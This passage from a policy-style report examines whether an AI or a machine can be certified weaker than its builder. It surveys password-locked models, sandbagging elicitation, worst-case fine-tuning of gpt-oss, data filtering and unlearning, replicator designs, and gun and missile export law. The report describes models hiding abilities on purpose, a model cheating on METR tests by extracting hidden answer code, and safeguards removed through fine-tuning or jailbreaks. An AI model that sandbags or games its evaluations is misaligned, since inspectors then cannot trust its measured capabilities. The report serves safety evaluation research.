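
A builder could deliberately lock its product in this way so that it did badly at inspection. An owner who knew the password could then bring the product to full strength just by entering it. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the risk of developers hiding abilities with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company concealed how much its cars polluted. The researchers did not test locks that a developer had also protected against fine-tuning.

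In a toy experiment, small models that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it afterwards, though both groups eventually unlocked. When a model fails to show an ability naturally, the causes may be more complicated than a password, so real models could be harder to unlock than any of these.

Another experiment, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of bringing out hidden abilities. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that fine-tuning succeeded in that experiment and activation steering failed. Activation steering adds a fixed adjustment to a model's internal signals as it runs.

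Le and colleagues offer an explanation for the failure. When they shifted one internal signal of a locked model towards its value in an honest reference, the score stayed low until the signal was nearly there, then rose sharply. Across eleven locked models, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The signal they had to change depended on how the lock was made, so a setting that worked on one kind of lock might not work on another.

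Such thresholds can mislead inspectors, because testers often increase their effort in steps and stop when the score no longer rises. With a lock like this, the score would stay flat through most of those steps and look like the model's limit. Later work on models that underperform on purpose, including *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), found that training on correct examples can bring out their hidden abilities, but that telling them apart from honest models is much harder.

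All these experiments concern abilities that a model already has. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they may be of little use for predicting what tools or further training could add. Success with password-locked models helps an inspector estimate a product's capability at delivery, but the upper limit must also cover abilities the product acquires later.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

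The closest real case to a certificate of weakness comes from OpenAI, which released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. The company could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it, so it wanted to know before the release how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger version as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights were not public.

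OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the upgraded gpt-oss was no stronger than o3, it should also be below that level. Here o3 stands in for the builder in the weaker-product rule, although it did not build gpt-oss.

The researchers considered upgrades by an attacker assumed to have technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not create a model of that quality from scratch. These assumptions describe the kind of upgrade budget that C(m, B) requires.

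The researchers first used reinforcement learning to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its other abilities. On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released version had scored zero because it refused to reply. After the extra training, the model outscored human experts, who scored about 20%. An inspector who looked only at the released version's score would not have known the model could do this.

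For biology, the researchers also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and correct faulty laboratory procedures. They used o3, the reference model that set the limit for gpt-oss, to put the errors into those procedures, so o3 contributed to the upgrade. The upgraded gpt-oss scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and one point above it on the fourth.

The upgraded model did about as well as o3 on average on four further tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. So whether gpt-oss was below o3 depended on which tests counted. OpenAI did not need it to be strictly weaker, because a model equal to o3 would still have been below "High". But the weaker-product rule requires the product to be strictly weaker, and an inspector could not have certified that from SecureBio's tests.

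In cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. They also tried examples from another model and several ways of choosing among repeated attempts, but none added more than four points. Since gpt-oss had already been trained extensively for this kind of work, it may have had little untapped ability left.

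Harder tests, in which models had to break into simulated networks, could not separate the two. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. A lower limit of zero for the stronger model does not help an inspector, because no product can score below it.

Wallace and colleagues estimate that the upgraded gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once. They think needing so many attempts would deter attackers who must avoid notice on a live system, but not necessarily those searching published code for flaws.

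OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the upgraded model did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI had an interest in releasing the model, but it also had the weights, experienced staff and the training software behind its own leading models, so few outside inspectors could have tried as hard. The researchers did not give the other models in the study the same extra training, and they expected most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, which makes the results more convincing where another model still came out ahead.

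The study could not cover every later upgrade. Wallace and colleagues list several that might take the model further:

- Larger and more varied training data. Theirs included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.
- Better scaffolding, such as software that keeps track of progress and divides the work among several agents.
- Specialist programs, or combinations with other models.
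- More training on general text, including documents on dangerous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out.

The testing also could not cover models that did not yet exist. An owner can train gpt-oss on answers from any stronger model that has become available since, much as researchers trained Orca.

OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a third area of risk, but Wallace and colleagues left it out because they considered the model far from a high level of this capability and thought extra training was unlikely to change that. An inspector applying the weaker-product rule would have to test self-improvement directly, because it is closer than biology or hacking to the ability to build another machine.

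### When can testers stand in for later owners?

OpenAI's conclusion depends on inferring that other people could not do what its researchers failed to do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines when that kind of inference holds. Redwood treats the testers as substitutes for the people who might misuse or upgrade a model, so the testers have to be at least as capable as those people.

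Whether testers can get more out of a product than its later users can depends mostly on which group has more labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists who might use a model. The same reasoning applies to an owner with $100,000 and a year to spend on upgrades. If a testing team with more money, skill and access could raise a product's score only from 50 to 58, the owner probably can't raise it to 70.

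Redwood Research limits this argument to settings that don't change. Fine-tuning and scaffolding methods may improve greatly after the test, and no team can reproduce the work of the entire machine-learning research community. Redwood suggests forecasting such improvements or repeating the tests as methods advance. Repeating them works if the developer keeps the model on secure servers and can respond to a bad result. If the weights have been published, the new result may arrive too late to be useful. This risk also affects how long a certificate should last.

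A model may also do poor work in a test because it holds back, dislikes the task or imitates what a person would do instead of using its own best method. Testers can train it on the task to remove such behaviour, but Redwood Research identifies three assumptions this approach relies on.

To stop a model from holding back, testers have to train it on tasks where it does so. Suppose they use five dangerous tasks for training and another five for testing, and one of the test tasks measures whether the model can secretly cooperate with another AI. If the model holds back only on that task, the training never penalises it for doing so. Under the weaker-product rule, an inspector who trains a product on ordinary programming may likewise not learn how well it could build another machine.

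The training also has to reward better performance. If people grade the answers, they must be able to recognise work that is better than their own. If they supply examples, their methods must suit the model. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to copy the experts might give up frequent checking, which had worked well for it.

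Lastly, the training has to succeed. Examples from experts are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. A model may never try the winning strategy, as happened with the locked model that produced random text. Some future models might learn over weeks of use in ways that short training sessions can't reproduce. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures like these than about a model that deliberately interferes with its own training. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

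Experiments with password-locked models can check some of these assumptions, because researchers know what score they are trying to recover. But they can know that score only if somebody has already seen the model's best performance. A safety margin can cover a small shortfall, but testers can't use these experiments to set one for an ability they don't know about.

A mathematical approach runs into the same difficulty. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a theoretical preprint, derives outer limits on what a system can do from a finite set of tests. The derivation assumes that in every test the evaluator came within a known distance of the best possible result. That distance is the elicitation gap, and knowing its size would already solve most of the problem.

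### When the tests are too easy or the model cheats

Even the product's present score can be hard to establish. METR measures AI models by their time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person two hours.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's private reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

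The result depended on how METR scored those attempts. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, gives the three values.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

The middle estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

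For the weaker-product rule, the right way to count cheating depends on whether the machine being tested is the builder or the product. A successful cheat doesn't show whether a model could have done the task properly. An inspector should therefore count cheating as failure to get a safe lower limit for a builder, and as success to get a safe upper limit for a product. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have a horizon of 11.3 hours as a builder and over 270 hours as a product. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is cautious for builders but can underestimate products.

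The test also contained too few long tasks. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the test's 228 tasks are that long. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already reached at least 16 hours. That figure can serve as a lower limit for a builder, but it can't show that Mythos Preview is weaker than its own builder, because it sets no upper limit on what the model can do.

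METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate of 12 hours came with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. An inspector could safely credit Opus 4.6 with only 5 hours if it were a builder, but would have to assume 66 hours, before adding anything for upgrades, if it were a product. To show that such a product is weaker than its builder, the inspector would need a lower limit above 66 hours for the builder, which METR's tasks can't reliably establish for any model.

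Longer tasks would help, but they take more time to write and test. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5 that September, it had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and was asking whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It was not asking what later owners could make of the model, and 10 business days of access through Anthropic's service could not show what an owner could do in a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote for METR that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also becoming harder to measure.

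Testing is more useful when the two machines differ greatly in capability. Lee gives GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, a horizon of about 30 seconds. If a builder at the level of Opus 4.6 produced a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the builder's cautious limit of 5 hours would be 600 times as long. The inspector could underestimate the product's horizon by a factor of 10, and upgrades could lengthen it by another factor of 10, and it would still be shorter than the builder's. This assumes the upgrade budget is too small to replace the product's model with a newer one.

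## Can a product be built so that it stays weaker?

Tests can't reliably show how capable a product could become after an upgrade. A builder might instead design the product so that raising it to the builder's level would cost a lot. In the earlier notation, K(m, s) should be large when s is the builder's score.

Some designs hide an ability that the product still has, as the safeguards on Fable 5.1 do, while others leave the ability out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around a model's abilities without removing them. An owner can elicit a hidden ability by getting past the wrapper but has to create one that the builder left out, and this difference usually affects the price.

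### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can remove documents on a subject before training a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*, using fairly harmless background knowledge as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A baseline model learned from all the documents, and the others learned from filtered collections.

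The filter searched for about 6,000 specialist terms. Its strictest version removed every document containing at least two of them, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that released the models, reports that the best filtered models scored near chance on questions about the filtered subject, with little or no loss on general tests.

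The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of papers the filter had removed. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the models had improved but still scored noticeably below the baseline. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

This resistance costs little to overcome. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of one such run at about $50 and say that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Full recovery might cost somewhat more, since the run left the models below the baseline. But O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can train a model for 100 steps can almost certainly train it for thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to get, because the papers and test questions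 they used cost over $200,000 to assemble. The cost of an upgrade therefore depends heavily on whether the owner already has the data.

An owner may not need to train the model. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of scientific papers, and tested their models on each question with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models scored near chance without the summary and almost as well as the baseline with it. The summary contained the answer, so the test shows only that the models could understand and use what they read. Still, a model with a search tool could fill many gaps in its knowledge this way.

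O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. Adding it to filtering stopped the models from using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and summaries together.

In autumn 2026 the paper's lead author, O'Brien (2026), wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and worried that the paper had made filtering look too good. In 2025 he had argued that a model adds little for someone who can already search for the missing information. He no longer found that argument convincing, because AI agents were speeding up his own experiments even though he knew how to program.

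### Does filtering work better on larger models?

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing individual medical words and phrases from the training data with the usual method of removing whole documents. Removing words and phrases left the largest model able to predict medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing documents was equivalent to dividing the computation by only about 30. An upgrade that fully reversed the word-and-phrase filtering would therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of about 7,000 on medical text.

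Filtering had more effect on larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good on others. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing cost at most $79, even for the largest model. Most of those sequences are public, so obtaining the data would add little to the cost.

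Recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations for the model with 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ for the one with 3 billion. Undoing the filtering might therefore take a lot of computation in much larger models, but the researchers trained only one model of each kind at each size. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took a smaller share of the original training as models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share, so an inspector can't yet confidently predict how much computation recovery would take in a much larger model.

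Fine-tuning on data that the filter allowed also restored some of the missing ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on measurements of how mutations affect non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap on viral proteins between that model and the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. When both models received the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered one kept a clear lead. The weaker-product rule requires the first comparison because the rule concerns the builder as it was when it built the product.

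### A filtered model can still beat its builder

The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered cybersecurity data out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial model whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November 2026. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. No outsider had verified the figures.

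K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor on that test. It would count as weaker than its builder if the unfiltered version had built it, but stronger if its predecessor had. Filtering makes a product weaker than it would otherwise have been, but may not make it weaker than its builder.

The weaker-product rule also concerns a different skill, since a model that knows no virology may still be able to write code that trains another model. Moonshot deliberately kept K3.1 Pro's general coding ability. Removing everything about programming and machine learning would address the rule more directly, but it would also remove much of what customers pay for.

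### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering can't change an existing model, so researchers have tried to remove knowledge from trained models, which they call unlearning. One method, RMU, trains the model further until its internal signals on an unwanted subject resemble random noise, while keeping its signals on other subjects close to what they were.

Rathi and Radford, who did not develop RMU, tested how long its effect lasted. The treated models were at first much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, but most of the difference disappeared almost immediately when the researchers fine-tuned them on medical papers. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with the finest filter needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model to catch up with an untreated model. The model whose training left out whole documents needed only 1.5 times as many. How much more durable filtering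 is than unlearning therefore depends a lot on the filter.

Owners can remove such a limit by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The models quickly regained their knowledge of the forbidden subject. The articles had not taught them this knowledge, so it must still have been in their weights. The filtered models gained nothing from the same training.

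### Why a fixed size is not a fixed level

A regulator might let a model with 70 billion parameters build only models with 7 billion or fewer. An inspector could easily check this by counting parameters. To get around the cap, an owner could enlarge the model and retrain it, or connect it to a larger one. But the owner may not need a larger model, because models of the same size can differ greatly in ability. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, did not try to make their 6.9-billion-parameter models match the best of that size. They stopped training once the baseline answered half the questions on their main biology test correctly.

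Small models can also reach scores that once required large ones, as Toolformer and Qwen3-4B did. If the size needed for a given score halves every h months, a model f times smaller than its builder can reach the builder's original score after h × log₂ f months. A model 10 times smaller would take about 40 months if the required size halves every year and 20 months if it halves every six months. These rates are only illustrations, but with any steady improvement, a fixed size cap eventually stops keeping the product below the builder's original score.

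The formula describes the best model that anyone could train at the capped size. A delivered model does not improve unless its owner retrains it or installs newer weights. Newer weights may soon be free to download. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months. Those estimates compare models of any size, so a regulator can't use them to decide how quickly to lower a cap.

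### Keeping the weights and delivering a service

A provider can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send it requests. The provider then controls any changes to the weights and can monitor use, update the safeguards or withdraw access. EleutherAI argues that hiding knowledge is a plausible safeguard only when the provider keeps the weights, because anyone who has open weights can fine-tune the safeguard away.

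Such a service can restrict help with building AI without changing the model's weights. O'Brien used Anthropic's Fable in his research on training models, and it started and monitored training runs without any problem. But its safeguards flagged tasks that involved making the computing infrastructure much more efficient, so he had to use the weaker Opus for those. He did not yet know how much difference this would make, and his is only one user's experience.

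Customers have other ways around a service's limits. Rathi and Radford note that people have found jailbreaks that take few resources, even for services that check every request and answer. Customers can also improve the software around a model without changing the weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, so the difficulty of that route depends on the provider's security. The provider can lift the limits with almost no effort.

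EleutherAI suggests that a provider offering a model as a service could filter sensitive knowledge out of the training data, keep it in a separate database and give only trusted users access. A customer who got past the safeguards would then find little sensitive knowledge in the model, but could still put the missing information into a prompt if it was available elsewhere.

### Machines that store no building instructions

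A physical machine can also lack the information it would need to build another. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the broadcast architecture, a design for replicators, or machines that copy themselves. An outside computer holds the plans and transmits instructions one at a time. The replicator carries out each instruction without storing it, and in this way assembles a second replicator. Both can then follow the same signal, but they stop copying when the signal stops.

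Merkle proposed an extreme version in 1992, in which molecular builders could barely follow an order such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left". Moving the computing elsewhere would make them smaller, simpler and easier to stop.

In von Neumann's design, a new machine can't reproduce until its parent gives it a copy of the instructions. In the broadcast architecture, machines never get their own copy and depend on a signal from an outside computer. Each replicator is still equal to the one that built it, so the weaker-product rule would forbid the copying unless the outside computer counted as part of the builder. In that case the product would be weaker than its builder, because it can't build anything by itself. Its generation rank may be full while it receives the signal and 0 when it doesn't.

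To remove this limit, an owner needs the instructions and something to store or transmit them. Memory is cheap, and Sitaker notes that even a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, had a gigabyte of it in 2016. An owner who recorded the whole broadcast could play it back. The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped to draft, recommend encrypting instructions, but the machines might still carry out an encrypted recording unless they could detect and reject old messages.

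Nobody had built these molecular machines, so there are no durability tests like those for AI models. The nearest measurement Freitas and Merkle report comes from living cells, where messenger molecules carry instructions from the nucleus to the machinery that makes proteins. In one experiment, researchers blocked the messengers for a single protein and cut its production by 98%.

### Missing materials, fixed plans and switches

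Freitas and Merkle also describe the vitamin architecture, in which a replicator needs parts or materials that it can't make and that don't exist in nature. To remove this limit, an owner must find another supplier or give the machine a way to make the missing item. Such limits may weaken as designs improve. Freitas and Merkle report that Merkle expected early molecular builders to depend almost entirely on ready-made compounds, and later ones to make more of these themselves.

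Other design choices are meant to stop replicators from evolving. Freitas and Merkle recommend giving up von Neumann's universal constructor, which could build anything it had instructions for. They also prefer a blueprint, which lists parts and where they go, to a recipe, which lists the steps of construction. A small change early in a recipe can alter the whole machine, which gives selection a wider range of variants to act on. The Foresight Guidelines add that replicators should encrypt their plans so that any copying error scrambles the whole plan. These measures address accidental changes, and an owner could bypass them by deliberately installing a new plan.

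A shut-off switch blocks an ability without removing it. The rules of BattleBots, a televised robot-fighting contest, require a robot to cut power to its weapons and wheels within one second of losing its remote-control signal. This protects people if the radio fails, but an owner with a few tools could rewire the robot. The Foresight Guidelines suggest programming an end date into replicators, but that limit would hold only as long as nobody changed the program or the clock.

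### Copies that work only at a lower level

*Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes something close to the weaker-product rule for a nanobot's building instructions. Nanobots are hypothetical robots of molecular size. In this scheme, an ordinary nanobot can use its instructions but never copies them. It downloads them from a master nanobot, which holds a master copy in a different format that can produce only ordinary copies. The master nanobot gets its master copy from a second-order master, and so on up to a few machines at the top.

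If copies have levels, a level-3 copy can produce level-2 copies, and those can produce level-1 copies, which can't produce any. A mutation at level 2 can therefore spread to level-1 machines but not to other level-2 machines. The line that carries the mutation ends for the same reason that a line of ever weaker machines ends.

The post acknowledges that the scheme would fail if a large mutation created a new way to copy the instructions, though this seems less likely than a mutation that disables an error check. A mutation near the top would also still be dangerous, because it could spread to everything below. The post suggests making the top machines few and large so that people can control or destroy them more easily. One commenter objected that this only moves the problem up a level, since people would then have to worry about faulty controllers.

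After another comment, the author decided the scheme was probably unnecessary, because checksums (short codes that reveal whether data has changed) and error correction could make harmful mutations extremely rare. But neither the scheme nor these checks would stop a deliberate upgrade. If the nanobots run their instructions on a general-purpose computer, an owner could break the chain by adding a program that makes copies of them at the same level. Unlike a rare mutation, this change could be made in as many machines as the owner liked.

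### What can an inspector check?

| Limit | Does it hide the ability or leave it out? | Ways around it | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Leaves it out | Fine-tuning, or putting the information in the prompt | Training data, and how quickly the ability returns |
| Unlearning | Mostly hides it | A little fine-tuning | How quickly the ability returns |
| Size cap | Neither | Better training at the same size | The number of parameters |
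| Service only | Hides it | Jailbreaks, outside software or stolen weights | The provider's settings and security |
| Broadcast architecture | Leaves it out | Recording the signal or adding memory | Whether the machine has memory and stops without the signal |
| Copying only to lower levels | Leaves it out | A new copying program | Whether the machine can run such a program |

An inspector can find some hidden abilities with little effort by fine-tuning a model on unrelated text. If a model that failed biology questions can answer them after training on general articles, it already had the knowledge. If it still fails, the knowledge may be absent or the safeguard may be stronger, so the inspector should also train it on biology. Sudden improvement then suggests that the knowledge was still in the model, as with RMU, while gradual improvement suggests that the model is learning it. The inspector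 needs access to the weights or a provider willing to run these tests.

For a filtered model, the inspector could also examine the training data, but would have to trust the developer to hand over all of it. Even with all the data, the inspector could not be sure what the model can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether models can develop unsafe abilities from harmless data that a filter has approved.

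The broadcast architecture is easier to check. An inspector can open the machine, look for memory, switch off the transmitter and see whether building stops. Showing that a fact is missing from billions of parameters is much harder. But the owner could install memory the next day, so the inspector would also need to know who has the instructions and what it would cost to get a copy.

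## How does the law classify things that can be converted or upgraded?

Long before AI, lawmakers had to decide whether to classify convertible things as they are or as they could become, and how much conversion work to assume. A box of gun parts can't fire a shot, but its buyer may be able to turn it into a pistol within a few hours. A missile with a heavy warhead can't reach some targets that it could reach with a light one. The laws don't compare a machine with its builder, but several contain something close to an upgrade budget.

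### Gun kits that "may readily be converted"

The US Gun Control Act of 1968 requires businesses that make or sell firearms to hold a federal licence, keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each gun with a serial number. A weapon counts as a firearm if it uses an explosive to fire a projectile, is designed to do so, or "may readily be converted" to do so. The Act therefore covers what a weapon can do when delivered, what it was designed to do, and what it could do after a modest amount of work.

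The leading decision on that phrase is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Some companies sold kits of gun parts without serial numbers or background checks, reasoning that a kit is not a firearm. Police sent about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017, but by 2021 the yearly figure had passed 19,000. The federal gun regulator, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), issued a rule in 2022 extending the Act's definition to kits that buyers could readily complete and to some unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's firing mechanism. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued.

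The justices based much of their reasoning on Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. In an ATF test, a person who had never seen the kit made a working pistol from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube videos.

To decide whether 21 minutes was quick enough, they compared the kit with a starter gun, which fires blanks at races and which the Act lists as an example of a weapon it covers. A starter gun has a blocked barrel, so it can't fire bullets as sold and isn't meant to. The Act can cover it only because people can readily convert it, and an earlier case had found that someone without special knowledge could do so in less than an hour with an ordinary power tool. The kit required no more time, skill or equipment than that, so the Act covered it too.

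The kit also had to count as a "weapon" before anyone assembled it. Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, argued that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its purpose is obvious. A novelist may call her draft a "novel", and someone may call a flat box from IKEA a table.

### What the decision left open

The starter gun example shows that some conversions are easy enough to count, but it doesn't establish how hard a conversion must be before it no longer counts. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, a kit that takes 50 minutes to finish with a household drill is probably a firearm. The Court did not say whether a kit that takes two days in a machine shop is also one. Gorsuch compared the problem to deciding when a heap of sand stops being a heap as grains are removed.

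The justices could leave this open because the challengers had argued that the Act never covers kits or unfinished frames, and one example of each that it does cover was enough to defeat that claim. The frame was another Polymer80 product, which a novice could finish in minutes by removing some plastic tabs and drilling a few holes. ATF accepted that the Act's definition of a weapon does not cover barrels, triggers or magazines sold separately, and its rule excludes raw castings and blocks that nobody could yet identify as part of a gun.

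The challengers' best argument was that Congress had mentioned combinations of parts in its definitions of silencers and destructive devices but not in this one. The justices replied that this definition could be narrower than those and still include some kits. They also addressed the worry that, if unfinished parts count as the finished thing, an AR-15 receiver might count as an unfinished machine-gun receiver, which would put a very common rifle under much stricter law. The government told the justices that AR-15 receivers do not count as machine-gun receivers, and the justices said that nothing in their reasoning suggested otherwise. An inspector who ranked machines by potential capability would have to answer the same worry, because a small change would often move an ordinary product into a stricter class.

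### ATF's list as an upgrade budget

Under ATF's rule, eight factors determine whether something can readily be converted (TechSpot lists them in its report on a later case). Most correspond to the money, time, skill and access in an upgrade budget.

| Factor | What the regulator considers | Part of the upgrade budget |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long the work takes | Time |
| Ease | How difficult it is | Skill |
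| Expertise | What knowledge and training it needs | Skill |
| Equipment | What tools it needs | Access |
| Parts availability | Whether it needs more parts, and how easily people can get them | Access |
| Expense | What it costs | Money |
| Scope | How much of the object has to change | None |
| Feasibility | Whether the work would damage or destroy the object | None |

The scope of a change would be a poor guide for AI models, because changing very few parameters can raise a score a lot. Feasibility matters less, because potential capability already excludes any change that would ruin the machine.

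The ATF test measures the effort required of a novice with ordinary tools. This suits a law about retail sales, but the weaker-product rule may have to deal with companies that employ specialists. The novice in the ATF test also used YouTube videos, without which the same kit might have taken much longer. A conversion can therefore become "ready" because someone else has published instructions, even though the object hasn't changed. ATF described a similar change in home gunmaking as a whole. In its view, equipment and designs were too expensive in 1968 for individuals to make firearms reliably, but 3D printing and reinforced plastics had changed this.

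### Can a budget be too vague to enforce?

The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* reports that ATF may consider factors beyond the eight listed, and that the rule sets no firm threshold for weighing them. On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that the provisions on kits and unfinished frames were unconstitutional, partly for this reason. O'Connor objected that the rule left ATF to determine subjectively when "a hunk of metal or plastic" becomes a firearm, according to Clements (2026) in *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions*.

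This does not contradict the 2025 decision. As The Daily Record's *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, judge rules* (2026) explains, the earlier case was about whether ATF had exceeded the authority Congress gave it. O'Connor considered whether the rule violated the Constitution, and he also found that it infringed the right to bear arms. Schwaar (2026) notes in *What This Week’s Texas Ruling Means for New York’s 3D Printer Gun* that his order covers only the manufacturer Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's members, and only for some of the manufacturer's products. Everyone else must still follow the rule, and the government can appeal.

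Other judges have been more tolerant of the word. ATF noted in its rule that "readily" also appears in the federal definition of a machine gun, and that courts had repeatedly rejected claims that it was too vague there, in one case as early as 1973. So the legal question isn't settled. Most machines aren't covered by anything like the right to bear arms, but the complaint about vagueness would apply to any rule that banned products someone could "easily" upgrade, because a builder would want to know before building a machine whether it was legal.

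A numerical limit would help, but manufacturers could design around it. If the law covered every kit that a novice could finish within an hour, they could design kits that took 65 minutes. ATF's list is harder to design around because nobody knows exactly which kits it covers, but O'Connor objected to it for the same reason.

The uncertainty is a bigger problem when a machine has to apply the rule. Schwaar reports that New York is preparing to enforce a law that would require 3D printers to block the printing of guns, and that California is considering one. Like the weaker-product rule, such a law restricts what a machine may build. Schwaar notes that printer companies may have to write software that applies a distinction courts are still arguing over. A printer could block a file that exactly matches a known gun frame, but it would have much more trouble classifying an odd-shaped block that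 needs half an hour of drilling to become one.

### Classifying the upgrade itself

AmmoLand's *ATF Revised Machine Gun Definition Does Not Go Far Enough* (2026) prints the May 2026 version of the machine gun definition, which uses a different verb. It covers a gun that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. Restoring something usually means bringing back what it once had or was made to have, so the word is closer to eliciting an ability than to creating one.

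The law also covers a part designed and intended solely for converting a weapon into a machine gun, even before anyone installs it. A regulator could copy this for AI and restrict a file of modified weights or a program whose only purpose is to raise a product's capability level. But the word "solely" would exclude most of the upgrades researchers have measured, because fine-tuning software, browsers and programs that manage several attempts all have ordinary uses.

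### Trading a missile's payload for range

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal agreement among governments to restrict exports of missiles, drones and their parts. Its strictest class, Category I, includes complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Governments apply a strong presumption against exporting them. They have more flexibility over Category II, which includes missiles that can fly 300 km but can't carry 500 kg that far (MTCR, 2017).

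A rocket with a lighter load can fly farther, so a seller could try to get a powerful missile into the less restricted class by advertising it with a very heavy or very light load. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments to consider the possible trade-off between range and payload when they review an export.

An invented missile shows how this works. Suppose it weighs 1,200 kg empty, holds 2,400 kg of fuel and expels exhaust at 2,000 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance, the loss of speed to gravity during the burn and the curve of the Earth, its top speed v and range R are roughly:

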